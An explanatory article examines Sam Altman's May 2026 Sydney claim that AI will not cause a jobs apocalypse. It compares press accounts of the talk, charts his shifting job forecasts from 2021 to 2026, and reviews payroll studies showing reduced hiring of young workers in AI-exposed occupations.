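# Sam Altman's May 2026 claim that AI will not cause a jobs apocalypse

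## What Altman said in Sydney on 26 May 2026

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On 26 May 2026 he told a business conference in Sydney that he did not expect AI to bring a "jobs apocalypse", a loose name for a fast, economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. He added that he had been wrong about how soon entry-level office jobs would disappear. The remarks drew attention because Altman had earlier talked of whole categories of work disappearing, and because at least one rival company was still warning of very large job losses.

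Altman cofounded OpenAI in 2015 and became its chief executive in 2019, according to the speaker notes for Stripe's *A conversation with Sam Altman*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, three and a half years before the Sydney talk.

Altman spoke at Accelerate AI, the first AI conference held by Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), the country's largest bank. He appeared by video link, and the bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, interviewed him for 45 minutes, according to *Matt Comyn urges Australia to resolve AI copyright standoff* in Capital Brief, an Australian business news site. Capital Brief put the audience at almost 1,000 institutional and business clients, while Comyn (2026), in *The AI future Australia chooses to build*, counted 800 customers, technologists, policymakers and AI builders.

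Comyn was not a neutral questioner. His bank has a strategic partnership with OpenAI, and FF News carried his remarks praising it. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026) reports that CBA, like HSBC, Amazon and Standard Chartered, had also announced that AI was replacing some jobs inside the company. On the day of the interview, Comyn was more guarded about jobs than Altman. He wrote in his article that some roles would shrink in number, that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work, and that nobody knew how work would change over the next three years. He thought an employer of CBA's size had a duty to avoid "false reassurance".

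### The wording

Most of the published information about the interview is in three accounts: the Reuters report, Commonwealth Bank's own write-up, *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), and Morrissey's report for the news agency AAP, *'Surprisingly dehumanising'*. Much of the other coverage is based on the Reuters report. TechCentral reprinted its text, and Davies (2026) took quotations from it for the Euronews article *No AI ‘jobs apocalypse’ so far, says OpenAI’s Sam Altman*, so their agreement with Reuters is not independent confirmation.

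In all three accounts, Altman says OpenAI has been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. The accounts differ in other respects, mostly minor ones.

| | Commonwealth Bank | Reuters | Morrissey (AAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | His "scorecard" on OpenAI's predictions in general | Predictions from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 | Predictions in general |
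| His error on jobs | "delighted to be wrong about that" | "delighted to be wrong about this" | Has the error, without "delighted" |
| The apocalypse | Absent | One that some companies "advocate or talk about" | One that some companies "advocate for or talk about" |
| The remaining risk | Absent | "it still may" | Absent |

The empty cells matter more than the stray "for" or the difference between "this" and "that", neither of which changes the meaning. The bank's write-up leaves out the apocalypse line, so the phrase that made headlines around the world comes only from the two news agencies. Only Reuters has the caveat. Altman was recalling people who told him he could have spared the world "a lot of fear mongering". He answered that he had seen a real risk and thought it right to talk about it, "and it still may". His sentence breaks off there, but it most naturally means that the risk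 may still come true. Davies took it that way, noting that Altman had stopped short of ruling the disruption out.

Reuters also opened its story with a firmer claim than Altman's quotation supports. The opening sentence reports him as saying that AI would not lead to a "global" jobs apocalypse. In the quotation, he says "I don't think we're going to have the kind of jobs apocalypse" that some companies describe. Reuters added the word "global" and left out his hedges, "I don't think" and "the kind of".

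### A report, a forecast and an explanation

Headline writers ran together several things that Altman said, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Altman said he had thought there would be "more impact on entry-level white-collar jobs being eliminated by now". Read strictly, this leaves room for real losses, as long as they were smaller than he expected. Commonwealth Bank's paraphrase narrows the admission further, to the short-term effect on such jobs. He gave no figure for either the losses he expected or those that occurred, so employment records can be used to check the outcome but not to measure how far off he was.

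He also made a forecast, and it is narrower than it sounds. What he rejected was the kind of collapse that "some of the companies in our space" describe, and he named none of them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) set the remark against the position of Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models. In the same week Anthropic's cofounder Chris Olah had told a Vatican conference on AI ethics that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour at very large scale. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, then. But how many lost jobs make an apocalypse, and over how many years? Altman did not say, and Reuters noted that he cited no job numbers. Suppose a tenth of all junior office posts vanished by 2030. He could call his forecast right, a critic could call it wrong, and nothing in the Sydney wording would settle the matter.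 (He has since gone further, writing that he was "pretty sure" AI had created jobs on balance, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating* recounts.)

Altman said he now better understood why the job losses had not come. He attributed this to the "human part" of work, the part of a job that depends on people wanting to deal with a person. According to Commonwealth Bank's *10 big ideas shaping Australia’s AI ambitions from CommBank Accelerate AI* (2026), he revised his view of AI's effect on jobs because he had realised that people would not be comfortable with AI doing even some fairly pedestrian tasks.

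His evidence was a trial on himself, in which he let an AI answer his email and workplace messages and then went back to answering some himself. That is thin support for a claim about the labour market. A preference for human contact would also seem to protect a chief executive's correspondence better than the jobs in question, because a junior analyst or programmer spends much of the day on spreadsheets, drafts and code that no customer sees. Reuters quotes Altman saying that what he learned had changed his view "in both positive and negative ways", and that the jobs picture would probably be very different from what OpenAI had thought.

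Any of these could be true without the others. Entry-level jobs may have survived until May 2026 for reasons unrelated to human contact, and they may still disappear later.

### Entry-level jobs, exposure and missing hires

An entry-level white-collar job is a first or junior post in office work, such as junior analyst, programmer, paralegal or support agent. People worried about AI came to focus on these jobs because employers tend to give beginners the work that is easiest to specify and check, such as summarising documents, writing routine code or answering standard questions, and language models are good at much of it. People also learn to do senior jobs by working in junior ones, so a firm that stops hiring juniors saves money now but may run short of experienced staff in ten years.

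AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If a paralegal's job consists of ten equally important tasks and a language model can help with six, the job is 60 per cent exposed. The number measures what is technically possible, but it doesn't show whether the employer has bought the software, whether a court would accept the result, or what the paralegal does with the hours saved. Employment in a highly exposed occupation can shrink because fewer people can produce the same output, or grow because the output has become cheaper and clients order more. Comyn made a related point when he wrote that many roles might look much the same while the tasks within them change. So "40 per cent of jobs are exposed" does not mean that 40 per cent of jobs will disappear, though people often quote it as a forecast.

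Displacement is the loss of work by people because AI now does it. Employers can cause it by hiring fewer people as well as by dismissing staff, though most people think of dismissals. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff, a fifth of whom leave or are promoted each year. It used to hire 20 people a year to replace them, but after buying AI tools it hires only ten. It has 90 juniors after one year, 82 after two and about 76 after three. Almost a quarter of the junior posts have gone without a single dismissal, so the firm has no redundancies to announce and there are no dismissed employees to interview. The loss falls on the graduates who would have been hired, most of whom will never know which posts they would have got.

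This may not show up in national unemployment figures either. Statistical agencies count people as unemployed only if they have no job and are looking for one, and the unemployment rate is their share of everyone working or looking. For example, a labour force of 10 million with 400,000 unemployed has a rate of 4 per cent. If 50,000 young people fail to get the office jobs they would otherwise have had over a year, 30,000 might take other work, perhaps in shops or cafés, and count as employed. Another 10,000 might go back to university and drop out of the calculation, while the remaining 10,000 keep looking. The rate would rise to about 4.1 per cent, which could pass for ordinary fluctuation even though entry-level office work may have contracted sharply and the 50,000 may have suffered a serious setback.

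This is why a stable unemployment rate is not enough to confirm Altman's report. Better evidence would come from hiring rates, and from comparing the number of young workers in exposed occupations with the number of older workers in the same occupations or young workers in other fields. Counting dismissals attributed to AI can overstate its effect, because a company can blame AI for cuts that had several causes. Comyn said those causes included genuine automation, a weak business cycle, earlier hiring decisions, and managers who cut staff first to force change. Altman's phrase, jobs "being eliminated", could cover both dismissals and posts that employers never fill, and he did not say which he meant.

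### How early it still was

Altman also said in the interview that companies had barely begun to use AI. This is an alternative explanation for the missing job losses, though he did not present it as one. He said OpenAI had "incredibly smart models" but that, judged by economic adoption, "we're still very early". Coding tools were the exception. He said their adoption by large companies was among the fastest he had seen for a new technology, but that even there "no one has a playbook" for spreading such tools across a firm securely and productively.

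If entry-level jobs have been safe because companies have adopted AI slowly, that safety is temporary. A preference for dealing with people could last for decades, but a shortage of know-how about installing software usually doesn't. Altman also expected the obstacles to fall. AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) now mostly work through channels built for people, such as email and chat, and he thought companies would find separate channels for them. He also expected AI that runs all the time and pursues a company's goals without waiting for a prompt. He warned against the "psychologically convenient" habit of treating such changes as far off. This doesn't contradict his forecast, but it makes the small number of job losses so far weaker evidence that few will follow.

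Altman gave something close to a deadline on one question, which was about productivity rather than jobs. Companies were spending heavily on AI, and Comyn's audience wanted to know what they were getting for it. Morrissey quotes Altman as saying, "The question is, where is the revenue?" Altman answered that everything was very new and would take a little longer. He told Comyn he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking the same thing "a year from now".

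That year ends in May 2027. Halfway through it, in November 2026, the bank held a second Accelerate AI conference, and the question was still open. Commonwealth Bank's *Accelerating AI*, the page for both events, lists a November session on why faster adoption was not yet producing value for every organisation. According to the page, AI use has surged across Australian businesses, but the productivity gains have yet to appear in the economic data. Firms that have not worked out how to get more from AI have less reason to do without junior staff, but they might find they can if productivity suddenly improves.

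### The customer-support remark

The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reports that Altman also conceded in the Sydney talk that some kinds of work, including customer support, would largely disappear. The article credits Reuters for the remarks, but the Reuters text contains no such concession, and neither do the bank's two write-ups or the AAP report.

In a public conversation in Washington on 22 July 2025, ten months before Altman spoke in Sydney, Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked him where he expected job losses and gains. Altman replied that some areas would be "totally, totally gone", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He gave the example of customer support, where he said an AI now picked up at once, made no mistakes and never transferred the caller. He added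 that it did not bother him at all that no person was on the line. Cyber Daily's *Altman says AI won’t create a job apocalypse* (2026) correctly dates the remark to July 2025, and Davies also says the customer-service prediction came before the Sydney appearance.

The other accounts do not mention the subject, but they quote only part of a 45-minute conversation, so it may still have come up in Sydney. Most likely, though, The Next Web combined an old statement with a new one. Either way, Altman could hold both views, because call centres employ a small part of any country's workforce and most of their jobs could disappear without causing a jobs apocalypse.

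## What Altman predicted about jobs before and after Sydney

Most press accounts treated the Sydney remarks as a change of mind. In the Fortune article *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, Rogelberg (2026) called them a reversal of Altman's June 2025 warnings about entry-level roles. Axios reported that he admitted he was wrong to expect AI to wipe out entire categories of jobs. In a separate post on X, Altman wrote that AI had probably created jobs on balance, which The Decoder called "quite the pivot from predicting mass layoffs".

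Altman's public statements about jobs do not fit this story well. Since at least 2021, he has said that AI will destroy some kinds of work outright and that people will find other things to do. He was still predicting that destruction in October 2026, five months after Sydney. He did revise how fast he expected it to happen, but it is hard to measure by how much because he seldom gave dates.

The evidence for a June 2025 warning is weak. Rogelberg quotes Altman as saying on Uncapped, his brother Jack's podcast, that "a lot of jobs will go away". But the rest of her quotation, which contains ellipses, gives his view that people have always been good at finding new things to do and that this will never run out. Fortune (2025) had printed a fuller version at the time, which shows that her first ellipsis omits his statement that a lot of jobs "will just change dramatically". That article presented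 the passage as a sign that Altman was still optimistic. Another Fortune (2025) article that month, about his comparison of AI with interns and entry-level workers, contrasted his upbeat tone with the alarm of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

The Sydney quotation in the Axios article is about how many entry-level office jobs had been lost by May 2026. Altman did not say in it that he had stopped expecting whole categories of work to disappear.

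Altman's January 2025 blog post *Reflections* contains a better candidate for a forecast that he later had to walk back. He wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced (Altman, 2025). That forecast at least had a deadline, though it did not mention job losses.

### Lost jobs and new ones

In March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT, Altman published the essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. He expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero once powerful enough AI entered the workforce, and he thought most people would end up worse off unless governments changed their policies. He proposed taxing large companies and land and distributing the proceeds to every adult citizen. He also wrote that people would discover new jobs, as they had after earlier technological revolutions.

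Altman has often said both that AI will eliminate jobs and that it will lead to new ones, though his emphasis has varied. When OpenAI announced the image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022, he wrote that AI would create lots of new jobs but that he ought to be honest that it would make some existing ones "not very relevant". In 2023 he told the journalist Rebecca Jarvis that it would "eliminate a lot of current jobs" and that people could make much better ones, as quoted in The New Atlantis. Fortune (2023) reports a milder version from India that June, when he conceded that "some jobs will go away" to an interviewer worried about how many people in the country did rote work.

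Altman's bleakest statement about jobs that year appears in Ross Andersen's profile for The Atlantic, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023). "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," Altman told him, complaining about people in AI who pretended that the technology would only assist workers and never replace them. The statement would be true even if AI eliminated only a few thousand jobs, though out of context it sounds like a forecast of mass unemployment.

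Altman defended the optimistic half of his prediction before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal said his biggest long-term nightmare was the effect on jobs. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create new ones that he believed would be much better. He also called GPT-4 a tool that was good at tasks rather than jobs, and said the exact impact was very difficult to predict.

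Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, objected that although new professions had always followed new technology, this technology would be different. He thought AI as capable as people would eventually replace a large share of human work, perhaps in fifty years. Altman agreed that very powerful systems would change the situation, but said he was "just more optimistic" that people would keep finding new things to do.

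That hardly answered Marcus's point that a machine able to do any job could do the new ones too. Altman has since offered better reasons. In India he argued that if every programmer became three times as productive overnight, the world would still want far more software than it got. According to the Federal Reserve's transcript of its July 2025 banking conference, he argued there that people's wants have no obvious limit, and joked that he was still waiting for the four-hour working week that people had expected from the industrial revolution. Neither argument quite answers Marcus's objection, because even unlimited demand creates jobs only if companies still need people to meet it.

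A third reason comes closer. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that people have a lasting advantage over AI because "we are hard-wired to care about other people", and we care little about machines. If customers want a person, a more capable machine is not a substitute. Altman had written about this "human part" of work almost a year before he told Matt Comyn that an experiment with his own email had changed his view of jobs.

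The same essay lists "whole classes of jobs going away" among the very hard parts of what is coming. Altman's other statements from 2025 were similarly mixed. In January, he said on the Re:Thinking podcast, "We always find new jobs" (Fortune, 2025). By August, he had said on another podcast that a new graduate should feel like "the luckiest kid in all of history", but also that some classes of jobs would "totally go away" (Lichtenberg, 2025).

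Altman became more openly reassuring over the following months, though not steadily. In December 2025 he said he was not a long-term jobs doomer. He was gloomier on 11 March 2026 at an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock, where he reportedly said nobody knew what to do about the shift in power from workers to owners (Lichtenberg 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He had already written in February 2025 that the balance between labor and capital "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. Around 1 May 2026, he posted on X that "jobs doomerism" was "likely long-term wrong". Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* reports that he also said OpenAI aimed to build tools to "augment and elevate" people, not entities to replace them.

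Both the December and May statements rely heavily on the qualifier "long-term." A person can believe that work will be plentiful in 2050 and still expect the next five years to be miserable for junior staff.

### How soon

Altman came closest to a written forecast about junior staff in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post. He asked readers to imagine a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks lasting up to a couple of days, but would need a lot of supervision. He suggested thinking of it as a fairly junior virtual colleague, then imagining a million of them, and then imagining such agents in every field of knowledge work.

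Altman didn't say what would happen to the human juniors. He gave no date for the agent beyond "eventually", and he wrote that life would go on mostly the same in the short run.

Four months later, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, hosts of the New York Times technology podcast Hard Fork, interviewed Altman and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, before a live audience in San Francisco. They asked about Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Lightcap said there was no evidence for it. He said OpenAI worked with all kinds of businesses and had not seen them replacing entry-level staff wholesale.

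Altman's answer was longer and more mixed. He accepted that some whole categories of jobs might go, that this would be extremely painful for the people in them, and that the change would probably come faster than earlier technological changes. But he expected entry-level people to "do the best here", because they were the most fluent with the tools. He also thought society had too much inertia for half of all jobs to disappear in one, two or five years, even if the technology was ready. The automatic transcript on Metacast, a podcast site, does not mark the speakers, but Lightcap refers back to these remarks as Altman's. UC San Diego's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman* (2025), a careers article about the event, also credits Altman with the optimistic view of entry-level work.

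Newton's own account, Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, confirms that both OpenAI executives thought the technology would take longer to spread through society than Amodei was suggesting.

In June 2025, eleven months before Sydney, Altman predicted that young workers would come out ahead. This undermines Rogelberg's account of his position at the time. It also fits poorly with Altman's statement to Comyn that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by May 2026. The two are compatible if, for example, he privately expected a tenth of those jobs to go by mid-2026. He could then have rejected a forecast of half within five years and still found a loss of 2 per cent surprisingly small. But Altman never published a figure, and in June 2025 he told the audience something close to the opposite.

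His next major appearance, at the Federal Reserve in July, did not clarify his position. He said that "no one knows what happens next", and that the economy was too complex and the technology too new for anyone's predictions to be worth much. But in the same conversation he declared customer support "totally, totally gone". *OpenAI CEO tells Federal Reserve confab that entire job categories will disappear*, a news report archived by News Sniffer, interpreted his remark as meaning that the transformation of customer service was already complete. He may have been confident about that one occupation and unsure about the rest, but people who heard only the remark about customer support could reasonably have taken it as a warning.

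### After Sydney

On 1 June 2026, six days after the Sydney interview, the television journalist David Faber asked Altman what had led him to think he might have been wrong. "I should say I'm not sure," Altman began, according to CNBC's transcript (2026). He then gave several reasons he had become more positive. He said the companies he knew that had adopted AI most heavily were also hiring the most. He had underestimated how "jagged" the models would be, meaning very good at some things and poor at others, such as supervising long and complex tasks. He also said people liked to work with, buy from and watch other people.

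When Faber reminded Altman that OpenAI had introduced GPT-5.2 as outperforming professionals across 44 occupations, Altman said he wished the company had said "small tasks in 44 occupations". That is a large correction, because an employer deciding whether to do without an employee needs to know much more than how a model does on small tasks.

His timetable for companies to see a return on their AI spending had also lengthened slightly. In Sydney he had said he would be more concerned if people were still asking about returns in a year. On CNBC he was willing to bet that results would match spending much better in "another year or two".

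Altman's boldest later statement is an X post saying he was "pretty sure" that AI had so far created more jobs than it had eliminated, which he had not expected. The Decoder gives no date for the post, but its article mentions Amodei's description of automation as a way of multiplying people's output. Rogelberg places that description in May 2026, so the article is from that month or later. Altman's claim is hard to support because, as The Decoder points out, no studies had shown a significant effect of AI on the labour market as a whole.

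The post also does not contradict Altman's "I'm not sure", because one statement was about the past and the other was mostly about the future.

In August, Altman gave his fullest account of the mistake on the entrepreneur David Senra's podcast. He had thought that "much more disruption" would come very quickly after GPT-4, with the whole software business open to new competitors. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* quotes him blaming the economy's inertia, because people keep buying from the same companies and want to use their tools in the same way. He thought this slowness would make the transition smoother.

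This puts the error in 2023, but two months after GPT-4 came out, he told senators that it was good at tasks, not jobs, and that its effects were very hard to predict. Either he was more measured in public than in private, or he now remembers a firmer expectation than he had. He was also talking about which companies would sell software, and a new firm can take an old one's customers without any change in the number of programmers.

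By October his predictions sounded more like those he had made in July 2025. He told an interviewer at Stanford's business school that AI would do huge numbers of today's tasks better, faster and more cheaply, and would entirely handle "wide swaths" of jobs, at least as people do them now. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*, reports that Altman also expected this to take longer than many people think.

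| Date | Where | What he expected for jobs | Time frame | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | *Moore's Law for Everything* | Many kinds of labour become nearly worthless; people find new jobs | Decades | Firm |
| May 2023 | US Senate | GPT-4 automates some jobs entirely; better ones appear | None | "very difficult to predict" |
| 2023 | The Atlantic | Jobs go away | None | "full stop" |
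| January 2025 | *Reflections* | First AI agents join the workforce and change companies' output | 2025 | "may" |
| June 2025 | Uncapped | Many jobs go or change; new things to do never run out | None | Firm |
| June 2025 | *The Gentle Singularity* | Whole classes of jobs go; people find new things to do | None | Firm on losses; "if history is any guide" on new work |
| June 2025 | Hard Fork Live | Half of jobs do not vanish; entry-level workers do best | Up to five years | Fairly firm |
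| July 2025 | Federal Reserve | Customer support gone; other classes of jobs go and new ones come | Present for support, otherwise none | "no one knows" |
| December 2025 | Interview | Not a jobs doomer | Long term | Firm |
| March 2026 | BlackRock summit | Workers lose ground to owners of capital | None | Nobody knows what to do |
| About 1 May 2026 | X | "Jobs doomerism" is wrong | Long term | "likely" |
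| 26 May 2026 | Sydney | No jobs apocalypse of the kind others describe | None | "I don't think" |
| 1 June 2026 | CNBC | People with AI outperform AI alone, and stay at the centre | "much longer" | "I'm not sure" |
| May 2026 or later | X | AI has created more jobs than it has cost | To date | "pretty sure" |
| August 2026 | David Senra podcast | Disruption slower than he expected after GPT-4 | Since 2023 | "I was wrong" |
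| October 2026 | Stanford | AI entirely handles "wide swaths" of current jobs | Slower than many expect | Firm |

### Whether he reversed himself

Altman did not reverse his long-run view. In his 2021 essay and 2025 statements, he predicted that some jobs would disappear and new ones would appear. In the Stanford interview, he said that jobs would disappear but young people would have new businesses to start. He did not predict permanent mass unemployment in 2025, and he still expected AI to eliminate whole occupations after Sydney.

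The near term is less clear. Altman says he expected faster losses, and there is no reason to doubt that he expected some. The best evidence of a reversal is his post on X, which implies that he had expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created by now, so his view of the short-term balance has changed from negative to positive. But he did not forecast net job losses by 2026 in any of the statements in the table, and he announced that expectation only when he said it had been wrong.

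It is also odd that Altman already had the reasons he gave for changing his mind. At Hard Fork Live, he had cited the inertia of society and said that companies which once planned to employ fewer programmers now wanted more. He had written about people's preference for other people in *The Gentle Singularity*, and had predicted in *Three Observations* that AI agents would be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others". He could fairly reply that he knew about these things but misjudged how strong they were, and on CNBC he did say "underestimated". That would be an ordinary revision, and a smaller one than the headlines suggested.

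The press coverage still has some merit. "Totally, totally gone" and "I don't think we're going to have the kind of jobs apocalypse" leave very different impressions, and most people hear only a sentence or two of what a chief executive says. In December and early May, Altman had limited his reassurance to the long term, but in Sydney he dropped that limit. Policymakers and students deciding what to train for would have been right to notice the change in emphasis, even though he could reconcile the two statements.

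Altman seems to have slowed his timetable and changed his emphasis while keeping his long-run view. It is impossible to say how much he slowed the timetable, because he never published the original.

### Which forecasts can be scored

A forecast needs an outcome that people can check and a date by which to check it, but most of Altman's have neither. For example, "Entire classes of jobs will go away" can never be proven wrong, because it could still happen later.

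Judging a forecast also means accounting for how confident the forecaster was. The usual tool is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way. If Altman's "may" in *Reflections* means something like 50 per cent, his score would be about the same whatever happened. The scores below therefore treat each forecast as a plain statement that the event would happen, which is a stronger claim than his wording makes.

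In *Moore's Law for Everything*, published in March 2021, Altman correctly predicted that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years. They were doing both well before March 2026. Whether these programs "can think", as he put it, is debatable, but this was a good forecast for 2021. It was about what software could do, and he did not say what would happen to lawyers' jobs.

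**Altman's forecast about agents joining the workforce in 2025 was half right, and early.** Agents did arrive in programming, but the output of companies generally did not change materially that year. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the year had brought agents able to do "real cognitive work". A year after the forecast, the computer scientist Cal Newport disagreed in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, recalling that OpenAI's chief product officer had promised agents that would fill in paperwork and book hotel rooms. Altman's later remarks support Newport more than they support his own earlier claim. He said on CNBC that the coding models got really good "late last year, early this year", and he accepted as fair the complaint that companies were still waiting for AI to show up in their revenue.

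*Three Observations* correctly predicted in February 2025 that life that year would be mostly the same as in 2024. This was a safe prediction, but it counts against the idea that Altman was forecasting imminent upheaval.

Altman's description of customer support as "totally gone" was wrong as a statement about jobs. Rogelberg cites Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment company Apollo, who noted that employment in call centres had held steady or grown despite wider use of AI. Slok attributes this to cheaper calls, which lead companies to serve more customers through more channels. Altman may have meant only that AI could now handle the calls, which is a claim about technology, or that the jobs would go eventually, which sets no deadline.

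Altman's forecast that entry-level workers would do best is still unresolved. He gave no date for this one either, but it compares younger and older workers, so payroll records sorted by age can test it at any time. It is the most useful of his forecasts for judging what he said in Sydney.

Altman made his most specific prediction at the Federal Reserve, where he suggested that a software application that cost $100,000 to write in 2020 might cost ten cents in 2030, a millionfold fall. He didn't say how many programmers would have work if the cost fell that far.

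## What employment records show for young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records show each employee's age, job and employer month by month, so researchers can use them to test both what Altman said in Sydney about entry-level office jobs and his earlier forecast that entry-level workers would do best. Three Stanford University economists published the best-known study of this kind in August 2025. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 per cent relative to that of young people in less exposed work.

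A year later, with records up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19 per cent in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They also found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy, which is compatible with a gap of that size.

### How the comparison works

The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing over 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because the employees of a firm that switched to ADP partway through would otherwise be counted as new hires. That left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month.

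Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped these people into six age bands and divided their occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Manual labour and cleaning fall in the bottom fifth, and software development in the top. The exposure scores come from earlier research by Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to estimate how susceptible each occupation's tasks were to language models. About 30 per cent of the employment records had no job title, so the economists filled it in where they could from the same person's records for other months.

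They then set each group's headcount to 1 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and tracked how it changed. Comparing young people in exposed jobs with young people in other jobs controls for anything that affects all young workers equally, and comparing them with older people in the same occupations controls for anything that affects the whole occupation. If demand for software had fallen, for example, a firm would presumably need fewer 45-year-old programmers as well as fewer 23-year-olds.

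Firms can also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose high interest rates force a mortgage lender to cut a tenth of its young staff in every kind of job. If lenders employ many young people in exposed occupations, those cuts will look like an effect of AI. The economists' regression compares groups only within the same firm in the same month, so equal cuts cancel out. If the lender cut 15 per cent of its young staff in exposed jobs and 10 per cent of its other young staff, only the difference would count. The method cannot remove a shock that hits one occupation inside a firm, such as a decision to move programming abroad.

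### A widening gap in a growing workforce

Imagine a workforce of 1,000 people, of whom 900 are older and 100 are young. Half the young people have exposed jobs.

| | Start | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older workers | 900 | 920 | 960 |
| Young, exposed jobs | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| Young, other jobs | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,059 |
| Shortfall of exposed young workers | 0 | 8% | 20% |

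If young people in exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, there would be 55 of them after three years. There are 44, a shortfall of a fifth. Yet the workforce has grown by 6 per cent, and the 11 missing jobs are about 1 per cent of the total. A relative gap can appear even when no group shrinks. If the exposed group had stayed at 50 while the other grew to 60, the shortfall would be 17 per cent.

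In the ADP records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. The 19 per cent figure is the exposed group's decline relative to the other group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Total employment in the sample rose about 6 per cent over the same period. Across all ages, employment grew 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

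These figures count against Altman's forecast about entry-level workers. In exposed occupations, employment of the youngest group fell by 11 per cent, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent. Young workers may catch up, but three and a half years after ChatGPT's release they were still falling further behind.

### Why 13 and 19 per cent are not one series

The 13 per cent estimate came from the regression that removes firm-wide shocks, which used data to July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) raised that estimate to 16 per cent in November 2025 after adding two more months of data. The 19 per cent figure is a simple comparison that does not adjust for what was happening at each firm. The gap on that measure was already 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months.

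The adjusted estimate has become less certain. Between versions, the economists improved how they matched job titles to exposure scores and began filling in missing titles. When they applied their August 2025 rules for including firms to the new data, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points, a unit close to percentages for small changes. If AI exposure made no difference, chance would produce a result at least that large about a quarter of the time. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up, rising from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. Under rules that include more firms, both declines are statistically significant, at 6.8 and 11.3 log points.

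The raw gap has kept growing, but the estimate that best separates AI's effect from problems at particular firms is now somewhat less well supported. The second most exposed group also shows a larger decline than the most exposed group, which is odd if AI is the cause, though exposure scores are rough and this may mean little. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say it raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

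### Fewer hires, not more dismissals

The employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed jobs opened because employers cut hiring of young people more in the most exposed jobs. Since 2022, workers of every age have joined and left firms less often. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what mass dismissals would produce. Base pay barely diverged between the two groups, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

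Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They used US résumés and job adverts covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 firms between 2015 and 2025. They identified firms that had adopted generative AI by searching the adverts for jobs dedicated to integrating it, then compared changes in junior and senior employment at those firms with changes at other firms. Junior employment at the adopting firms began to fall relative to other firms in the first quarter of 2023. Like the Stanford group, they traced this to fewer people entering junior roles.

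The design's strength is that a firm shrinking at every level would not produce that result. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that already planned to employ fewer juniors may well be more likely to advertise for an AI integrator. The date is also suspiciously early. OpenAI released GPT-4 only in March 2023, and few companies are likely to have reorganised their junior work around ChatGPT within four months of its launch. They may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, not because it was already doing it.

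In March 2026, Anthropic published research that found no systematic rise in unemployment in exposed occupations but a 14 per cent fall in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds into them, according to an online summary, *AI Slows Youth Hiring Without Increasing Overall Unemployment* (2026). The unemployment finding was inconvenient for Anthropic, whose leaders had been warning of very large job losses.

European researchers have found much the same. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the French central bank published in October 2026, reports that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Terminations fell too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. An Irish government report quoted by Gizmodo likewise found that adjustment had come mainly "through changes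 in hiring and entry".

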